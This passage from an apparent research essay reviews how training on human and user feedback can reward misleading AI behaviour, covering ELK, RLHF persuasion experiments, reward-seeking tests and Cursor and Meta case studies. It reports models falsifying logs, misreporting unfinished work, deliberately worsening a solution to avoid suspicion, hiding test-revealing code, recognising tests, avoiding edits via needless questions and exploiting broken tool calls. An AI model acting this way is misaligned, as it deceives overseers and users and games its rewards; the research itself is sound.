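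Other ratings can remove it. Suppose the developer knows, from the panel's comparisons of reports with and without a timetable, that losing the timetable is worth −0.5. A proven success without a timetable looks worth 0.5, so the success alone must be worth 1. The equation then gives C = −1. This works only if a trial's worth is the sum of the worth of its parts, which Lang and colleagues also assume.

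The developer's estimate of the panel's beliefs doesn't have to be exact. A developer who assumes 80% instead of 70% infers that C is −2, and one who assumes 60% infers −0.5. Both values are wrong, but both still make concealment worse than disclosure. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, as long as there is no ambiguity.

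They tested the method in four settings with a penalty of r = 1:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Ordinary training | Training that models the belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Tries, with full logging | Stops after the drivers (correct) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that it means success | Skips the installation | Installs with default logging (correct) |
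| NumPy, 50% | 10% that it means success | Installs with detailed logging | Installs with default logging (correct) |

The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages. The ratings therefore determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. They allow a very high value for success with suppressed errors, which would encourage the agent to suppress errors every time. Only the NumPy results support the method, because Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result in the second row to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the rewards compatible with the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training.

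The method also needs a record of what actually happened, which evaluators lack. A penalty for concealed failures works only if the training algorithm can tell them from silent successes. In the town, the simulator's log would show the difference.

Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, the general properties a person cares about. Suppose the panel gives 2 points to plans it believes are fast but unreliable, and 5 to plans it believes are fast and reliable. Reliability is then worth 3 points. If a plan got 5 points because its report left out the failed tests, the developer can lower its score to 2. But if every plan had seemed to the panel either both fast and reliable or neither, the developer could work out only the combined value of the two features. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's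 beliefs complete when the beliefs vary enough to rule out this ambiguity.

Nobody has a full list of the features people use, let alone of their beliefs about them. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute for the true model can be good enough if it can represent everything the true model could, which they call covering the true model. They suggest building this substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. The paper is theoretical, so the suggestion still needs an experimental test.

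### When the system writes the report

Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions, which excludes a complication central to the flood example. In their examples, the installer writes the log, and the agent can only suppress errors or ask for more detail. They mention but don't analyse an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are gaining value.

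The equation behind the theorem holds for any report that gives the evaluator a definite belief, including one the system writes. But writing the report changes how much the system can gain by misleading people.

The flood assistant can now falsely write that the plan passed the severe flood test, instead of only omitting the failure. If the panel thinks this claim is 90% likely to be true, the report looks worth 0.8, twice as much as a report that omits the result at q = 0.7. Reports on successful plans can make the same claim truthfully without giving up the timetable. The assistant therefore has less reason to spend a page on proof, but more reason to make false claims. Even if a false claim is no worse than an omission, the panel overestimates a report containing one by 1.8 instead of 1.4.

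Written reports can also weaken the link between ratings and the work done. In the CUDA example, the agent still needed a real installation to get a success message into the log. But if the panel judges only the report's text, identical reports get identical ratings whatever happened in the simulator. The highest-rated policy would write the same persuasive report every time, and running the forty scenarios would raise its rating only if that made the report more convincing.

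That is an extreme case, because real evaluators can check some claims and notice contradictions. False claims also have to appear in some trials before training can reinforce them. Experiments with human evaluators, such as those by Wen and colleagues, are needed to tell how close trained systems come to this extreme.

The panel could also learn to discount what the assistant writes. If every report claims success and the panel knows it, the claim tells the panel nothing beyond the general success rate of 60%. Evidence that only a successful plan can produce remains useful, provided the assistant can't alter it. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a language model changed a file without a simulated evaluator knowing, and the evaluator then believed the model had completed a checklist. A simulator log would protect the town only if the assistant couldn't edit it.

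### Asking the system what it knows

The panel could ask the assistant whether the plan failed any tests. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research organisation EleutherAI, describes some form of asking as the most common way to find out what a model has learned. But the answer would be another report from the assistant. Rewarding honest answers separately from good results may help, though someone still has to tell which answers are honest.

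In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem with an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A model predicts what a camera will show if the building's machinery carries out a given plan, and a search picks the plans whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

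To predict the video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers questions using the model's internal calculations. The developer trains the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

Training could produce a reporter that translates what the model has worked out into human terms, which they call a direct translator. But it could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. Applied to the question "Did the plan fail a test?", the two would answer as follows:

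| What happened | What the two pages show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plan passed | Clear evidence of success | No | No |
| The plan failed | Clear evidence of failure | Yes | Yes |
| The plan failed | No sign of failure | Yes | No |

People can confidently label the cases in the top two rows, but the reporters give the same answers on those cases, so the labels can't show which reporter the training has produced. If a case like the last one gets into the training data, the panel labels it "no". The truthful answer then counts as an error, so training favours the human simulator.

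Better records help up to a point. In the town, someone could read the simulator's log and correctly label some of the failures that the pages conceal. Those labels would count against a reporter that predicts the panel's opinion, but not against one that predicts what a careful auditor would find, which would still be wrong wherever the auditor is. Similarly, Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend adding independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but expect that a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of the sensors.

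Their argument shows that this kind of training can fail, not that it usually does. They want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible counterexample. They also find it plausible that simple training would produce a truthful reporter, since the most natural way to answer may be to translate what the model has already worked out.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later invited proposals, and its *ELK prize results* discuss one that uses the difference in the bottom row. A human simulator gives the same answer to any two situations that look the same, while a direct translator can tell them apart. A developer could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

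Christiano, Cotra and Xu hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Two years after that date, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. They add that questioning a policy about its work would bring evaluators closer to seeing the whole trial, but requires a way to translate the model's concepts into human ones.

Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to avoid the need for a full translation. It aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay in place from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras, by detecting when the model reaches a familiar prediction through an unfamiliar internal process. In the town, such a detector might flag a report of success that the model produced differently from its reports in cases where someone had checked the simulator's log. The panel would not learn what had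 gone wrong, but it would know which report to investigate.

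## Do trained systems learn the task or learn to please the evaluator?

The theorem about partial views identifies the behaviour that looks best to an evaluator, but real training may never find it. Experiments are needed to check whether it does, and they must test two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that training on human ratings makes wrong work more convincing. The other is that a trained system comes to act on its beliefs about its grader, the person or program that scores it.

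Suppose the flood assistant leaves failed tests out of its reports. This may be a habit it learned because such reports scored well, or the assistant may have worked out what the panel rewards. The panel gets the same misleading report either way. If the assistant then learned that an auditor now reads the simulator's log, a habit would persist until further training changed it, while an assistant that tracks its grader would start to disclose failures at once.

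### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes errors more convincing, using two tasks with known answers. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

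The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one for question answering and one for programming. For question answering, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they used the proxy already described, which rewards a program for passing the two simplest tests.

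People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from the models before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. For question answering, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could look at the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

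| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

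The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the increase either. People also didn't try less hard. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. Correctness rose, and evaluators' false approvals increased much less than under the flawed rewards. In question answering, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this reward had not improved the arguments. The problem therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

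### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about costs. After training, it defended the same answer with invented quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator agreed because of the statistics.

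The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments became more consistent. Before training, an argument might defend one option at the start and the other at the end, which revealed the mistake.

In programming, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one case the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator caught only the original's error. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their tests. These programs also contained fewer of the lines that experienced programmers check first, such as lines that fail on unusually short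 inputs.

None of these changes requires the model to represent its evaluators. The reward and the evaluators both relied on simple tests, so repeated updates are enough to produce programs that satisfy both.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly on another model, which researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with ordinary RLHF, Wen and colleagues' improved probe did little better than chance. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore miss errors that became convincing as a by-product of training.

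### Problems with the experiment

There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The models were small even by 2024 standards. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so an evaluator with three minutes can only look up a few points. The programming reward was coarse because it used only two tests, while a developer with 34 tests would normally use them all. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of different abilities.

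Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on the experiment, raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the question-answering runs, the experiment's code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the passage.

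Under these conditions the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to make its answers sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the version that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning, and the full passage for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy reward, the opposite of the original result.

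In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text explains why the model could not learn the task, but it can't be the only reason accuracy declined, although the article says it is. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

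The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the article, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

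That version includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real evaluators rarely have time to check a long source. They now describe their trained model as a "model organism", a system researchers build to display a problem so they can study it. This is a weaker claim than in the original paper, which presented the behaviour as a result of standard practice and contrasted it with experiments that use brittle rewards.

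The human evaluators did have the full passage, so the rise in false approvals is still a real finding about people, but its likely cause has changed. A reward model that can't see the passage is in the same position as a panel that sees only a two-page report. The question-answering experiment therefore shows that training against a judge who can't check the facts can produce arguments that also persuade people who could check them, at least under time pressure. It gives little indication of how often this happens when the judge has the source. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they do dispute that this experiment measures how strong that incentive usually is.

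Training on preferences doesn't increase every form of dishonesty, either. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that fake compliance with a harmful request by giving an answer that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong. Among six public models, those trained only on example answers faked slightly more often than those trained on preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison of six models could detect only a large effect, and this faking differs from defending a mistake.

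### Claims about work that was not done

An agent that works on its own for an hour usually ends by reporting what it did, and the evaluator may have little else to judge it by. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, describes tests of whether models misreport their work. One test gives the agent an impossible programming task and checks whether it submits a change and falsely claims to have completed the task. In another, called Log Falsification, the agent records values that exceed a required limit and faces penalties unless it falsifies the log.

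The post reports that OpenAI's o3 model misbehaved in 95.2% of Log Falsification trials late in its capabilities training, before any safety training. The released version did so in 0.7%. The test strongly pushes the agent to pursue a goal, so the 95.2% figure doesn't describe ordinary use. But the two results show that a model can misreport its work almost every time in a given situation, and that later training can nearly remove the behaviour there.

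Developers also describe such behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The paper also cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In its intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

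Højmark and colleagues do not trace either case to human feedback. Much of the training of programming agents relies on automatic tests, which can also reward the appearance of success.

### Does reward become the goal?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people misunderstand what reward does. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and this can happen without the system representing the reward, let alone wanting it.

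A system can learn a rule that differs from the aim of its reward. In a well-known experiment, a program was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right. Similarly, the flood assistant might learn to include maps and state its conclusions confidently without forming any idea of a panel that likes them. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can consistently earn high reward without any concept of reward.

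On the other side, Højmark and colleagues, citing earlier work by Carlsmith, Ngo and others, argue that training on many different tasks should favour a general rule over narrow ones once a model is capable enough to use it. "Work out what this grader likes and provide it" helps on almost every task, while "include a map" helps only where graders like maps. A language model doesn't have to discover the idea of a grader by chance, because the text it learned from includes plenty about exams, software tests and the training of AI systems.

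These positions conflict less than they appear to. Turner's argument shows that reward need not become the goal, and his opponents argue that in capable systems it often will. They disagree about how training turns out in practice, so evidence can help decide between them. One model may also behave in both ways. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary conversation a model might rely on simple habits about what satisfies users, but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

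They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The term covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that does what the developer wants behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to test cases where the developer and the grader prefer different things and see which preference the model follows.

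Putting the grader's preference in the prompt sometimes shows clearly whether a model is trying to do the task or please the grader. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for a random odd number, while stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and returned 4. But a capable model may recognise the arrangement as a test. One model followed the user's preference because it reasoned that the real graders would reward that. Its response appeared to put the user first, even though it was trying to please the graders, which is the behaviour the test was meant to detect.

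Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, including company style guides, meeting transcripts, news articles and research papers. Each set of about 4,600 documents described what one party preferred. The researchers left out descriptions of AI systems acting on those preferences so that the model wouldn't simply imitate an example.

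The team trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs, and the team calculated

grader gap = (share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

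If the shares are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

The opposing party is necessary because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, the team changed models' beliefs about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and began to use them. A model that reads only about the grader might assume that users want what the grader wants.

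### The gap over a training run

The team applied this test to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law, and set these three against each other. They tested quotation marks and error handling as well as list comprehensions. The team trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

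They measured each share p by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a share close to 0% or 100% has little room to move further in that direction. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 72% counts about the same as a rise from 95% to 98%.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become more likely to follow whatever they had read, those gaps should have grown too.

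The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on programming tasks with a moral dilemma and on a set of agentic programming exercises. The agentic exercises resemble real work more closely than the short problems do, so the average may overstate the effect in practice. The models may also have recalled the invented documents less often in those exercises.

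### Promises that depended on the grader

Quotation marks have no moral weight, and a model might follow a grader's taste in them while refusing to lie for it. The team therefore wrote documents in which one party rewards finishing the task at all costs and the other demands honesty. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the programming task without it. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise:

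| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one trial, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that admitting defeat would fail the grader's unit tests, so it made the promise and then used the tool. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how typical such reasoning is.

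The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Nearly all of the difference between the two copies came from the one that learned the opposite, which became honest even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. This suggests that the honesty, too, depended on the grader, which a simple increase in lying would not have shown.

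The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent in general. The documents can therefore influence behaviour in ways the researchers didn't intend, although comparing the two copies removes some of this effect because both read about honesty.

The pattern was similar on Log Falsification. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

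### Does the test measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the favoured party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

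On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader. The team attributes this to the trained version rather than the test, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its role less well than the other two. That is plausible, since training had moved the gap towards users. But it also means that the size of a single gap is a less reliable guide to which party a model favours than changes in the gap are.

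A more independent check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the files that contained the tests. On list comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, against 2 for the original. Redwood had already noticed that the gpt-oss-120b version seemed to have absorbed the cheating more deeply. The invented documents didn't mention editing test files, so the models appear to have learned something broader than that one trick.

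Even so, the method has weaknesses that the researchers themselves point out:

- They had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before the test worked. If a new model shows no gap, it may not be reward-seeking, or the set-up may simply not suit it.
- Training on 20 million tokens of invented text could change a model in other ways. The team didn't compare the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated tasks.
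- Documents about one party may be more believable than documents about another. This could bias any single gap, but it is less likely to explain a change between checkpoints that read the same documents.
- The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of a single model family.
- Future models may recognise that someone has planted a belief and hide how they would otherwise act.

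The team also considered whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or recalled more because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the rise.

### Reasoning about graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3's written reasoning during the same run. They call reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a task's story "metagaming". In alignment tests, the share of trials in which the model suspected it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no tasks of that kind. In ability tests this suspicion stayed at zero, but broader reasoning about scoring and oversight increased in both kinds of test. In Log Falsification, this broader reasoning increased while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase.

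More reasoning about graders didn't always mean worse behaviour. In one test, the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers. Its reasoning covered a growing range of ideas about what might earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of the run as at the start. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks also remained very rare.

Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. The share of trials with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in Log Falsification, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible programming task. In a test where a high quiz score would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the large fall in Log Falsification means that the model became honest for better reasons or that it stopped writing this kind of reasoning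 down. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training trials, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. Anthropic describes the changes as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cautions that grader awareness isn't the same as reward-seeking, since a model can notice its grader and still act for other reasons.

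### From automatic graders to human ones

The o3 run focused on capabilities, and the grader in the invented documents was a program that scores code automatically. Redwood's cheating models also learned from automatic tests. None of these experiments measured how training on human judgement changes reward-seeking, so applying their results to the flood panel is an inference.

The effect may be weaker when the evaluators are people. Højmark and colleagues chose programming because it offers clear cues about what earns reward and because developers train models on it heavily. Human ratings are harder to predict, because people disagree with each other and even with their own earlier choices. An assistant therefore has less to gain from trying to work out the preferences of twelve people who disagree than from reading a test file.

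Most systems trained on human judgement get their reward from a reward model, an automatic grader that consistently favours certain features. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which a model read invented documents about what reward models score highly and then behaved accordingly. The experiment shows that a model can act on such information, but the researchers set out to produce this behaviour, so it doesn't show that ordinary training on human ratings would produce it.

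A direct test would apply the method to checkpoints from a training run that used human ratings. One copy of each checkpoint would learn that the raters reward frank reports and the developer wants reassuring ones, and the other would learn the reverse. If the gap between the copies grew from earlier to later checkpoints, the model would be learning to follow its raters' preferences, even against its developer's wishes.

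## What happens when the evaluators are users?

A product's users judge its answers whenever they press a thumbs-up button, keep a suggested change or write an annoyed reply. Developers can turn these reactions into rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the attractions: the feedback is free, satisfied users tend to use a product more, and a model can adapt to each person's needs. Users also bring real tasks, whereas a paid panel often works on invented ones.

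Suppose the river town puts its flood assistant on a public website with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A resident asks whether she has to leave. The assistant answers, "Your street should be fine," and she presses thumbs-up within seconds. If the street floods that night, she is unlikely to change her rating. Her neighbour gets more cautious advice, spends the night in a school hall and comes home to a dry house. He may press thumbs-down, even if leaving was the right decision given the risk.

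Users usually see one answer at a time, so their reactions don't provide the paired comparisons that the Bradley-Terry model needs. A developer can instead train a reward model to predict the chance that an answer will get a positive reaction. Most answers get no reaction, and the users who react may differ from those who don't.

Users' messages may also reveal their opinions, mood and loneliness, and training can teach a model to vary its answers accordingly. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. But paid annotators who chat with the model themselves, like the crowdworkers in the study by Bai and colleagues, also reveal some information about themselves.

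### A new version every five hours

Programming is a favourable case because users can run the code they receive. Cursor trains its Composer models mainly in simulated programming environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor gives another reason to make training realistic. A model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake, and it then behaves differently from how it does in production.

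In 2026 Cursor described how it also trains Composer on what its users do. The company calls this real-time RL, and one cycle takes about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards. Daily Dose of Data Science gives two examples of what counts: whether the user kept a suggested edit, and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.
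2. The training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they cover.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and people's reactions to it supply the next cycle.

Because the cycle is so short, users are nearly always reacting to the version that Cursor is about to update, which reduces the risk of overoptimisation. The rewards are still noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of them.

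Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, a margin of error, or whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Kept edits and dissatisfied messages also resemble the behaviour that supplies the reward. Improvement on these measures shows that training affected real users as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the code was better.

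A model can become less useful even as users keep a higher share of its edits. Suppose it attempts 100 requests, of which 60 are easy and 40 are risky. If users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones, they keep 74 of 100. If the model then stops attempting 30 of the risky edits, users keep 59 of 70. The share rises from 74% to 84%, although the model completes 15 fewer tasks.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

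At one point, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Suppose a kept edit scores +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better even when the request is clear.

Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues report that a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to avoid editing from ever reversing. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the share, but they don't explain the quirk or the exact change.

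The other hack exploited how Cursor collected its data. Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues say Composer figured this out, but ordinary updates could produce the same behaviour without any insight. On a hard task, attempts with valid calls usually fail, which makes valid calls less likely. Attempts with broken calls are discarded and cause no update, so broken calls gain some of the probability that valid calls lose.

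### Do real users make hacks harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training, because the model can exploit any step between the user's action and the reward. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and will object, which alerts developers to the problem.

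Cursor's own examples only weakly support this claim. The company says it discovered the needless questions through monitoring, not complaints. In the case of the broken calls, it had been throwing away the examples that could have carried users' objections into training. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that when this later model learned to exploit synthetic tasks, the company again found the problems with monitoring tools. Cursor had to look at something other than the reward both with real users and in simulations.

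Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is correct, but both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

The claim is most plausible for faults that users notice immediately, such as a program that won't start. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Users will also have seen less of the work that produced that outcome.

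### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

A chat about a bad day produces no code for the user to run or edit, so Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model on Love Reactions instead (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). These are heart emoji that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot, and only about 0.1% of messages received one.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that earning hearts makes anyone return, because enthusiastic people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

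Han and colleagues then fitted a reward model to a million messages, a tenth of which had hearts. They tested the model on ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to earn hearts. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals low scores because people rarely give refusals a heart.

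Next they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but different weights on predicted hearts. Randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
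| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is relative, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The researchers' 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37% is probably too narrow, because it assumes that prompts are independent when one person can send many.

Farewells rose because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. When one user greeted the chatbot, a high-scoring reply thanked them for the chat and wished them a wonderful day.

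Farewells can account for only a small part of the gain. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of messages raises the total number of hearts by about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. The length of replies barely changed, but both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

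The version with the largest increase, 28%, lost 16% of its helpfulness score and also declined in safety, although the paper's summary of results describes the increase as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The researchers considered the moderate version the better balance. They suggest that future training should reward hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, so that extra cheerfulness can't make up for a less useful answer.

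### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

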